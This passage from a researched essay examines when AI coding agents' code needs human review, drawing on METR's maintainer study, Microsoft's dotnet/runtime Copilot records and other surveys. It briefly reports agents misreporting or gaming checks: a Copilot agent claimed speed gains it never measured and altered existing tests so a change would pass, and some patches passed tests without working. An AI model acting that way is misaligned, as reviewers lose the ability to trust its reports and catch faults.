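The script's short life only partly justifies skipping review. If a company relies on the script's answer to decide how to spend $50,000, and a wrong answer wastes all of it, the expected loss is $5,000 and the review is well worth doing. At these numbers, review pays for itself once a defect would cost more than $1,000. Errors in analysis scripts are also hard to notice because a wrong total looks just like a right one, whereas a dashboard that won't load is obviously broken. Andrew Ng makes a similar point in *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others* about backend code, the part of an application that users don't see. A bug there can corrupt a database that then returns wrong results only occasionally.

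*C* also has to include harm to other people. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, is happy for people to vibe code a personal tool whose bugs would hurt only its owner, but calls the practice "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people will use. Fowler extends the acceptable use slightly, to a close group of collaborators who understand and accept the risks.

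People can sometimes reduce *C* instead of reviewing the code. Willison has seen stories of people who vibe coded a feature on top of a paid online service, set no billing limit and ran up thousands of dollars in charges. A spending limit would have capped the loss without a review. A sandbox also limits the damage, by confining a program so that it can't reach anything important. Anthropic's Claude Artifacts, for example, runs small programs in an isolated part of a web page and blocks their requests to other sites.

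### What developers hand over

The work developers say they delegate fits the rule fairly well. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to hand over work that was easy to verify, self-contained, dull or of no lasting importance. One said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude", but conceptually difficult work and design problems did not. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

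They also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, including interactive dashboards and other small tools, would not have happened without it. If such code had to be reviewed, some of it might never be written. Suppose a dashboard costs almost nothing to build and would save its owner $80 of time, while a review would cost $100 and skipping it carries an expected cost of $30. The owner comes out about $50 ahead by skipping the review, but the dashboard isn't worth building if it has to be reviewed.

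Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Twelve survey respondents named prototypes or small projects as suitable for agents, and none called them unsuitable. For high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, none called agents suitable and eight called them unsuitable. For business logic, such as a company's refund rules, two called them suitable and 15 unsuitable. The numbers are small because respondents chose which tasks to mention. The researchers recruited people active in AI projects on GitHub, who probably like agents more than most developers do, yet none of them thought agents were suitable for working entirely alone.

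All 13 observed developers kept control of the work, but not all of them did it by reading the agent's code. Nine, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change. Three others were doing unfamiliar work and didn't necessarily read the code. Instead, they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output closely and sceptically, and two of them refused extra software packages that the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote the code himself. People may therefore skip reading unfamiliar code because it takes them longest to review, even though that is where they are least able to spot a mistake.

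Larger surveys suggest that supervision remained common as agent use grew. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), nearly 72% of developers said that vibe coding was not part of their professional work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,100 people. In that survey, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 63% rarely or never let them run unattended.

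Supervising an agent, however, is different from reading its code. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. Of these, 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it (recording it in the project), and 58% said their teams used AI on business-critical or mission-critical services. The survey doesn't show whether the unchecked code was in those services, and Sonar sells tools for checking code. One possible reason developers skip the check is that reviewing AI code can take more effort. In the survey, 38% found it harder to review than a colleague's code, while 27% found it easier.

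By May 2026 Willison himself no longer read every line his agents wrote, even for production. He compares this to using another team's software at a large company, where he would read the code only if something went wrong, but he notes that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect. He also worries that each success makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment. The worry is reasonable, because 50 pieces of unread code without a failure are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a defect rate of almost 6%. If a defect would cost $50,000, that rate could mean an expected loss of nearly $3,000 per piece.

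### If code is cheap to replace

Better models reduce *p*, and a bolder version of the argument holds that they will also reduce *U*, the upkeep. If an agent can rewrite a program cheaply, nobody needs to understand the old code to maintain it, because they can replace it with a new version. Hashimoto came close to this position after the Bun port. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that programming languages used to be "LOCK IN" and increasingly aren't, that Bun could move to probably any language in a week or two, and that "Rust is expendable". He was talking about languages, but the same reasoning applies to badly written code.

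Rewriting the billing service without reviewing the code would save money only with good tests that are kept from one version to the next. Bun's port cost about 31 cents a line, so rewriting all 5,000 lines at that price would cost about $1,550. Two rewrites over three years would cost about $3,100, less than half of the $7,200 in extra upkeep. But if nobody reads the new versions, each has a 30% chance of containing a $50,000 defect, which adds $30,000 in expected losses over the two rewrites. Tests that caught 95% of those defects would cut the expected losses to $1,500, and rewriting would then be cheaper than upkeep.

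Programmers have already replaced code this way where such tests exist. Willison lists a chain of parsers for HTML5, the language of web pages, starting with Emil Stenström's in Python and followed by versions in JavaScript, OCaml and Swift. The programmers used coding agents and checked the parsers against a shared conformance suite, html5lib-tests. In one benchmark, the Swift version took 1.3 seconds and the Python version took 4.2.

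Vibe-coded programs seldom come with a suite like that. Their requirements are scattered through a long conversation, the code and the habits of the people who use them. Some of those requirements arose by accident. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of programming sessions, describes "context momentum", in which the model's early reading of a request steers later work in a direction that is hard to change. One user decided to add animations, apparently because the model's existing code made them easy to add. An agent that rewrites the program from the old code can't tell which features somebody wanted, and it may also copy bugs, as Bun's agents did.

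Until someone writes down what a program should do, its owners depend on being able to change the code they have. Fowler warns that messy code is hard for both people and models to modify, though he concedes that better models might overcome this.

### How long throwaway code lasts

The calculation for the analysis script assumed somebody would delete the script after a day. Programmers often object that throwaway code tends to stay in use. Vibe coding is less than two years old, so there is little direct evidence, but spreadsheets are a useful parallel because office workers also build them quickly for themselves.

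In *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008), 15.7% of respondents said they created spreadsheets that often became "permanent assets" of their organization, rising to 47.4% in the group whose spreadsheets had more users. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019) found that 35% of the staff who answered at one university said their spreadsheets typically lasted one to two years, and 16% said longer. *Spreadsheet Hell* (2008) lists four projects that took between three and twelve months to build and had been in use for between 14 months and nine years. That list covers only projects still in use, so it leaves out any that people abandoned. These figures suggest that many spreadsheets disappear, but that the ones other people come to rely on are much more likely to stay.

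*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, describes people giving up on vibe-coded projects when the code became too buggy or complex.

Agent code that people mean to keep does last. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked, for at least five months, the lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source projects. With every pull request counted equally, developers had changed or deleted 24.1% of the lines from agents working under a developer's supervision, compared with 34.5% of human lines. Code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, showed no clear difference from human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the data in 88 ways, and hardly any made the supervised agents' code look shorter-lived than human code. But maintainers had accepted all this code, so it is a poor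 guide to how long code in weekend projects lasts. A line can also go unchanged because nobody uses it or dares to change it.

Even a small chance that the script stays in use can change the result. Suppose 10% of such scripts do, and each of those costs an extra $1,000 in repairs and confusion. The expected cost of never reviewing a script rises from $30 to $130, more than the $100 review. But the team could instead review only the scripts that stay in use. If a late review costs $200, because the author has forgotten the details, and prevents the extra $1,000 in costs, it adds an average of $20 per script. The total is then $50, half the cost of reviewing every script at the start.

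Putting off review works only if someone notices when a script has become permanent. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) argues that AI makes this harder to notice. Managers and clients have long mistaken polished prototypes for finished products, but the engineers who built them generally knew what shortcuts they had taken. A vibe-coded prototype can work as well as it looks, and its author may not know what is missing.

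Willison has the same trouble with his own projects. An agent can produce a long history of changes, good documentation and thorough tests in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking whether the code is any good. He would rather know that somebody has used the program every day for two weeks. Daily use is an easy way to find the faults users run into, but it is much less likely to reveal a billing error that affects one customer in a thousand, or a security hole that only an attacker would look for.

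## The view that passing tests falls short of production quality

Daily use reveals only the faults that users happen to encounter. Automated tests have a similar limit, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Programmers therefore test a few cases and assume the others will behave the same way.

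People who think that passing tests is not enough for production accept that coding agents have become very good at passing them. They argue that a maintainer also has to read the code, fit it into the rest of the project and change it later, and that test results give little information about any of this.

Suppose an online shop needs a function that converts prices into euros, and an agent writes this one:

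```
def price_in_euros(price, currency):
    try:
        return price * get_rate(currency)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The tests convert a few prices at known exchange rates, and they all pass. But `except Exception` catches every kind of failure, so when the exchange-rate service goes down, the function returns zero and the shop charges nothing for its goods. A maintainer would probably notice that line, and might also know that the project already has a conversion function, which rounds to the nearest cent because the invoices need it. With both functions in use, some prices on the website won't match the invoices, and whoever next changes the currency rules has to find both. It would be easy to write a test for the outage, but much harder to write one that shows whether the shop needed a second function.

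### Why maintainers need to understand the code

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) is the classic account of what maintainers know beyond the code. Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with its part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that someone who has it can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

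A programmer who has the theory of the shop's software knows that the rounding exists because of the invoices, and why the conversion function is separate from the one that adds tax. The programmer can also see that a request to sell in Swiss francs is another case of something the program already does, and so can tell where the change belongs.

His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and another wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and written design discussions, and could ask the first group for advice. When it sent over its plans for the extensions, the first group instantly spotted several major cases where the plans ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group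 proposed simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Each of those additions may have worked. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce correct behaviour, and that only someone who has the program's theory can tell which ones fit it. Tests check behaviour, so they can't show which ones fit the theory.

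Naur calls a program dead when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By that definition, a program that an agent wrote and nobody has read is dead from the start, unless the agent counts as having the theory.

Naur's reasoning rules out that exception. He held that a theory depends on recognizing similarities between situations, and that these similarities can't be reduced to rules, just as those between faces, tunes or tastes of wine can't. In 1985 this seemed to put theories beyond the reach of computers. Neural networks have since learned to recognize faces and tunes without written rules, so the argument no longer shows that a model can't build a theory of a program.

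Memory is a more practical obstacle. When a conversation ends, an agent loses whatever it worked out about the program but didn't write down, and Naur's central claim is that no written record holds all of it. The next agent has to rebuild the theory from the text. Naur considered this strictly impossible from documentation alone, and laborious even for people with some knowledge of the original, because the new theory may not match the code. Agents read far faster than people, which reduces the effort but not the risk of a mismatch. The Bun port avoided much of this problem because Sumner had written the original himself and kept the new version close to it.

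Naur also preferred rewriting a dead program from scratch to reviving it, and he expected the new team to gain its own theory by solving the problem afresh. But if agents do the rewriting and nobody reads the result, the owners get new code without gaining that theory.

Naur's evidence was a few stories about large projects, some of them second-hand. They explain why a maintainer might reject working code, but they don't show how often this happens.

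### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a study measuring how often maintainers would merge code that had passed its tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

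The maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests. SWE-bench's hidden tests had passed 265 of them, and METR used the 31 that had failed to check the tests. The code came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in human patches and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. For each one, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being fit to merge.

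METR made some allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which the agents hadn't been told to write. The reviews were also less realistic than usual because the maintainers had to work without the projects' automatic checks, which no longer ran on such old code.

### Why METR also tested human patches

Maintainers disagree about what is good enough to merge, and the same maintainer may be stricter on some days than on others. If METR had only counted rejected agent patches, it would have blamed the agents for this inconsistency. So it also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average they rated them 90% of the way to being fit to merge, so many of the rejections probably concerned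 final details on which maintainers differ.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a normalized score of 50%. The division is exactly right if a patch that deserves merging has a 68% chance of acceptance, whoever wrote it, and a patch that doesn't deserve it has no chance. In that case

accepted share = 0.68 × deserving share

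and dividing by 0.68 gives the deserving share. If maintainers sometimes accept bad patches, the normalized score makes the agents look better than they are. If the maintainers recognized some of the old fixes and went easy on them, the true baseline is below 68% and the score makes the agents look worse.

### How many passing patches the maintainers would merge

The normalized maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without normalization the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalization. The maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says roughly half of the passing patches are unfit to merge even after adjusting for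 noise, though the averages suggest a little above 40%.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, the acceptance rate for human patches, which rests on only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points.

METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. Its check of the 31 failing patches supports this, since the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues involved. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that about 15% of all tasks had tests that could reject correct solutions. Even if an agent's patch was correct for all of those tasks, and the maintainers would have accepted these patches as often as the others, the gap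 would still be about 15 points.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is not just due to fussiness about details. METR tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being fit to merge. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, yet the agents' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. The maintainers also did not become stricter as they saw more patches for the same issue. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one person judged the pytest patches.

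### Why the maintainers rejected them

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two kinds of patches are wrong, and better tests could have caught many of them. So part of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions comes from weak tests, not from an inherent limit of testing.

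The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 raised the acceptance rate only slightly, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and had no problem worse than poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. This change matters because a reviewer can often fix a style problem with a short comment, whereas a patch based on a misunderstanding of the bug may need to be redone from scratch.

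METR also converted both sets of scores into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

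Each horizon is a rough estimate because most SWE-bench tasks are short and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data. But the two columns differ widely for every model except the oldest.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR's study does not establish whether maintainers' approval is falling further behind test scores. On its main estimate, the maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. That is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and it depends on just five models. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The trend also varied by project. The gap shrank by about 12 points a year for scikit-learn but grew by more than 20 for Sphinx and pytest. METR's comparison of how fast time horizons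 doubled under each standard was even less precise, with a 95% interval for the difference more than 13 years wide.

### Larger changes in METR's earlier study

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes an earlier experiment in which the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR took 18 issues from two mature projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of eight million lines, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests. METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

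The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as is. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get each of these four ready to merge, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task.

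One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. This is tricky because a computer may store a single emoji of a family as several linked symbols. The human version counts the characters, then steps through the text and collects the part it needs. The agent's version starts with three checks, absent from the human version, that reject arguments of the wrong type. It then lists every character boundary before extracting the text. For valid input the two versions appear to return the same results. Someone who knows the project would have to judge whether the extra checks are an improvement, because that depends on where the library normally does its checking.

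The March study is better evidence about what maintainers accept because it used real maintainers who did not know the source of each patch, and it had a human baseline. The 2025 study had no such baseline, so nobody knows how many human patches METR's staff would have rejected. The staff also required tests and documentation, while the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, so the earlier result of zero was bound to be harsher.

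A result of zero can also hide a lot of progress. METR's staff counted a patch as fit to merge only if it had none of five kinds of fault. If the faults are unrelated, an agent that avoids each kind 50% of the time avoids all five only 3% of the time. That rises to 33% if it avoids each kind 80% of the time, and to 77% at 95%. Real faults are probably related, but an agent can still improve steadily for a long time while almost none of its patches are ready to merge, and then the share can rise quickly.

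### How far the results carry over to 2026

METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompts and scaffolds could fix many of the remaining problems. Resubmitted patches would still need review, though. If each resubmission had the same chance of acceptance as the first attempt, an AI patch that passed its tests would need about 2.5 reviews on average before a maintainer accepted it, and a human patch about 1.5. In practice, a reviewer's comments should improve the odds for both.

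The study's age is a bigger limitation. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the March study, more than a year ago. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of checkable tasks that the best models can complete has grown about fifteenfold since then. Maintainers might now accept a much larger share of patches, so the 24-point gap can't be assumed to hold for today's agents. Maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that good documentation and tidy formatting will matter less to AI systems, which can hold more in memory than people, but thought it somewhat unlikely because both help any large project.

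*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests that five coding agents submitted to live projects. Maintainers merged many, closed a substantial share without merging, and left others open. Common reasons for not merging were failing tests, incomplete fixes, timing, and the way a project organizes its work. A good patch can therefore go unmerged, so counting merges measures quality less well than asking maintainers for their reasons, as METR did.

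### Verifiable and open-ended work

A wider dispute is whether AI is improving only where a machine can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main concern is whether AI can automate AI research. In the first results from CRUX, their project for testing agents on long, messy tasks, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents had written. Academic reviewers, like software maintainers, cannot decide whether to accept a submission just by running a test.

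Ten days later, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but still did worse than people on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America describes evaluations that METR's staff found useless, and a task in which models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

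These findings are compatible, because a gap can grow while both sides improve. For example, if success on checkable tasks rises from 20% to 80% and success on open-ended tasks rises from 5% to 25%, the gap grows from 15 to 55 percentage points. But the open-ended rate has grown fivefold and the checkable rate fourfold, so open-ended work is catching up in relative terms. Claims of a growing gap therefore need to specify whether they compare differences or ratios.

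One round of rejected papers also shows only that a gap exists. Yes-or-no reviews miss any improvement in papers that still aren't good enough, and METR's 2025 count of zero mergeable patches had the same limitation. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, which should show whether the gap is growing.

The outcome may depend on whether AI can judge work as well as produce it. Developers can't train models on good design the way they do on bug fixes, because no program can score design. METR suggested in 2025 that language models might judge such work. If their judgments were reliable enough to train on, the difference between checkable and open-ended tasks would be a temporary result of how developers train models. The poor scores on philosophical arguments are a reason for doubt, though judging philosophy is very different from reviewing a patch.

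## Which kinds of tasks succeed in practice

METR's maintainers reviewed patches for tasks that researchers had chosen. In ordinary work, users choose which tasks to give an agent, so the results depend on their judgment as well as on the agent's ability.

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed record of such work in dotnet/runtime, the core of .NET, which runs programs written in C# and related languages. The project has about 14 million lines of code, some of it decades old, and a mistake in it can affect millions of developers. Stephen Toub, who also led the Copilot runtime port, collected the data.

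### Ten months in dotnet/runtime

Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, engineers used GitHub's Copilot coding agent to open 878 pull requests. Only people with maintainer rights could start the agent, by assigning it an issue or typing a request. It then worked in the cloud, mostly unattended, and delivered a pull request. Reviewers merged 535 of the pull requests, 253 were closed without being merged, and 90 were still open. The agent's merge rate among decided pull requests was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft staff and 79.7% for outside contributors.

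Some pull requests were closed for reasons other than the agent's mistakes. In 56 of the closed pull requests, the agent had changed no code, usually because the engineer had lost interest or somebody had already fixed the problem. Without them, the success rate is 73%. Toub also had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the closed pull requests by reason. It attributed only 41 to a wrong approach, while 112 had expired after 30 days without activity. Those 112 are hard to classify as failures or not, since reviewers may have ignored some because they looked bad.

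Engineers added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, whereas 10% of merged pull requests written by humans contained commits from someone other than the author. About 30% of the agent's merged pull requests needed no further changes after a person reviewed them.

The merged code seems to have held up. The team later reverted, or undid, three of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 from everyone else (0.8%). With only three cases, the agent's true rate could be from 0.1% to 1.6%. Faults also had little time to surface, because 59% of the agent's pull requests dated from 2026. The count also leaves out smaller bugs, because teams usually revert a change only when it does serious damage and fix lesser problems with another change.

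### One Saturday's issues

On a Saturday in October 2025, Toub spent an hour assigning more than 20 old issues to the agent from his phone. By evening he had reviewed 22 pull requests. The agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5.

One issue described occasional failures in .NET's JSON library caused by a thread-safety bug, which appears only when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time. Toub included his suspected cause and a rough idea of the fix in the request. The agent confirmed the cause, fixed the bug and added a test. The review took about ten minutes.

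In another issue, someone proposed that .NET reject regular expressions such as `^*`, which means any number of repetitions of the start of the text. The agent made the change neatly but had to alter existing tests to make them pass. When Toub read those alterations, he realized that the old behaviour was deliberate, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. This counts as a failure in his statistics, although it saved him several hours of investigation. The change could also have been merged by mistake, because the agent had done exactly what the issue described and a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have seen no problem.

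The agent's pull request for the BCrypt issue closed without a merge after more than 20 commits. The issue proposed using BCrypt, a cryptography library built into Windows, in an internal function that computes SHA-1 hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The agent's first attempt was cluttered with conditional sections for different operating systems, and moving the code into separate files took several rounds of feedback. The agent could not run the code on Windows. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which somebody would have had to investigate.

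Toub had worked out most of the design for the thread-safety fix before the agent began. For BCrypt, the agent had to choose the design itself and could not check whether its choice was good. He concluded that the agent was excellent at carrying out well-specified changes, very good at investigating problems and relatively poor at designing solutions. He rated its investigative ability partly on another bug from the same day, in a regular-expression engine he knew less well. Finding the cause might have taken him a day, but the agent found it and sent a one-line fix, which he reviewed in five minutes.

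### Success by size and type

Small changes succeeded most often, but success did not keep falling as changes grew.

| Lines changed | Share merged | Merged, out of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80% | 128 of 160 |
| 11–50 | 77% | 150 of 195 |
| 51–100 | 75% | 78 of 104 |
| 101–500 | 64% | 126 of 197 |
| 501–1,000 | 68% | 30 of 44 |
| Over 1,000 | 72% | 23 of 32 |

The fall to 64% is probably too large to be chance. The rise to 72% rests on only 32 pull requests and could easily be chance, though Toub has a plausible explanation for it. Changes of a few hundred lines often involve several parts that affect one another, whereas the very large ones tended to be mechanical jobs with a carefully defined scope, such as moving .NET from Unicode 16 to 17.

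In January 2026 Toub asked the agent to remove checks for old versions of .NET that always gave the same result and were no longer needed. The change touched 112 files and deleted 2,404 lines. Nearly every edit followed the same rule, so the job was long but not difficult. Even so, the agent at first searched only part of the project, and Toub had to tell it to search the rest.

The type of task made a bigger difference than its size. The table leaves out 26 pull requests that fitted no category.

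| Type of task | Pull requests | Share of decided ones merged |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or cleaning up code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Performance work came last because the agent couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. It could write complicated code that processes many values in a single instruction if somebody told it exactly what to do, but it claimed large speed gains that it had never measured. The team then taught it to call a bot that runs speed tests on several kinds of machine. On one later task, the agent got disappointing test results, worked out that its approach was flawed and tried a better one, but that pull request didn't merge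 either.

Writing tests came second, but the merge rate doesn't reflect the risk that an agent will write tests that record whatever the code does now, including its bugs. When somebody later fixes such a bug, the test fails and the fix looks like a regression. About two thirds of the lines in the agent's merged pull requests were test code, so reviewers had a lot of it to check.

The agent also tended to stop at the literal request. One engineer reported that .NET mishandled spaces when decoding Base64, a way of writing data as plain text. The agent correctly fixed the reported case within minutes but didn't look for other versions of the same bug, which the engineer then found and fixed himself.

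### What written instructions changed

In the project's first month with the agent, the agent proposed code that it could neither compile nor test, and strangers mocked the results online. The team had started on the day GitHub announced the product, with no written instructions and without knowing that the agent's sandbox blocked the downloads .NET needs to build. The engineers then unblocked the downloads and wrote a file explaining how to build each part of the project. The success rate was 38.1% for pull requests from before these changes and 69% for those after.

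Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model. The direction of the effect is convincing, since an agent that can't run its code has lost its main advantage. Its size is much less certain, partly because the agent opened only 24 pull requests in May. The 38.1% success rate matches 8 successes in 21, and with so few cases the true rate could have been between about 21% and 59%. The size is also hard to estimate because the engineers learned which tasks to assign and got better models over the following months.

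Later instructions covered conventions that a newcomer would not guess. For example, the project's tests must not check the exact wording of error messages, because .NET translates them on some systems. The agent also often exposed internal functions so that it could test them, which is risky because other code may come to depend on them. It did this much less after the instructions discouraged it.

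### People choose the agent's tasks

All these figures depend on which tasks the engineers chose to delegate, so an agent's merge rate can fall even when it gets better at every kind of task. Suppose reviewers merge 90% of an agent's routine work and 40% of its hard work, and engineers give it four routine tasks for every hard one. Its overall merge rate is 80%. A new model then raises the two rates to 95% and 60%, and the engineers start assigning as many hard tasks as routine ones. The overall merge rate falls to 77.5%.

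Something like this may have happened at Microsoft. From November 2025 to March 2026 the monthly success rate stayed between 69% and 72%, while the models improved a great deal. The gap between the agent and Microsoft's staff is also hard to interpret. Toub notes that people kept the complex work that needed judgment and gave the agent more limited tasks, which should have raised its success rate. But they also used it to try out ideas they expected to abandon, which lowered the rate.

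### Pull requests in Python projects

Open-source projects offer a much larger sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, up to 20 November 2025. Five coding agents had written 9,428 of them, and maintainers had merged 77% of those, compared with about 85% of human pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap, with merge rates of 76.8% for 31,268 agent pull requests and 82.8% for 6,135 human ones.

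The ranking of the agents by merge rate depends heavily on which projects people used them in. Maintainers merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 76% of those from Claude Code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for some projects accepting far more pull requests than others. For a typical project, it estimated a merge rate of 84.3% for Claude Code and 73.5% for Codex, which reverses their order, though the difference could be chance. Codex probably did much of its work in projects that merge nearly everything. Devin ranked last both before the adjustment, at 38%, and after it, at 43%.

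The researchers used software to group the pull requests by topic, then checked a sample by hand. People used agents mostly for documentation, tests and updates to outside packages. Maintainers merged more than 80% of most routine types of change, such as build scripts, package updates and corrected typos. Merge rates for user interface work, logging and new functions were mostly between 60% and 80%. The lowest and least stable rates were for adding language models to a program, evaluating machine-learning models and changing JSON templates, whose format other parts of a program may depend on.

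The pattern broadly matches Microsoft's and has the same weakness. People seldom asked agents to change software licences or handle access tokens (a program's credentials), yet those changes had some of the highest merge rates. Agents may be good at them, or people may have delegated only the easiest ones. The differences between types of task also shrank over time. In the last quarter of each project's use of agents, many types had merge rates between 60% and 75%, and the rate for tests had dropped sharply.

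A merge can also be weak evidence of quality. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that, in one curated set, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. In many of those cases, the person who asked for the change was probably approving it in their own project. At dotnet/runtime, only 2.6% of the agent's merges took less than an hour, and the median was about two days. Its 67.9% merge rate is therefore much better evidence of quality than a higher rate from a project where nobody reads the code.

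### The same tasks, tried repeatedly

Benchmarks avoid the selection problem by giving an agent the same tasks several times. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) analysed an average of 4.8 attempts at each of 45,769 tasks. All attempts succeeded on 49.8% of the tasks, all failed on 32.5%, and only 17.7% had mixed results.

Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends much more on the task than on luck. This resembles the earlier example in which retries did more harm than good. The 32.5% slightly overstates how many tasks the agent can't solve, because a task with a 10% chance of success would still fail five times in a row 59% of the time. Some of these tasks would be solved with more attempts, and others may have faulty tests.

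### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more recent estimates of how often the company's own agents, working without human help, finished tasks that its researchers delegated. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimates for 1 August to 18 October were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

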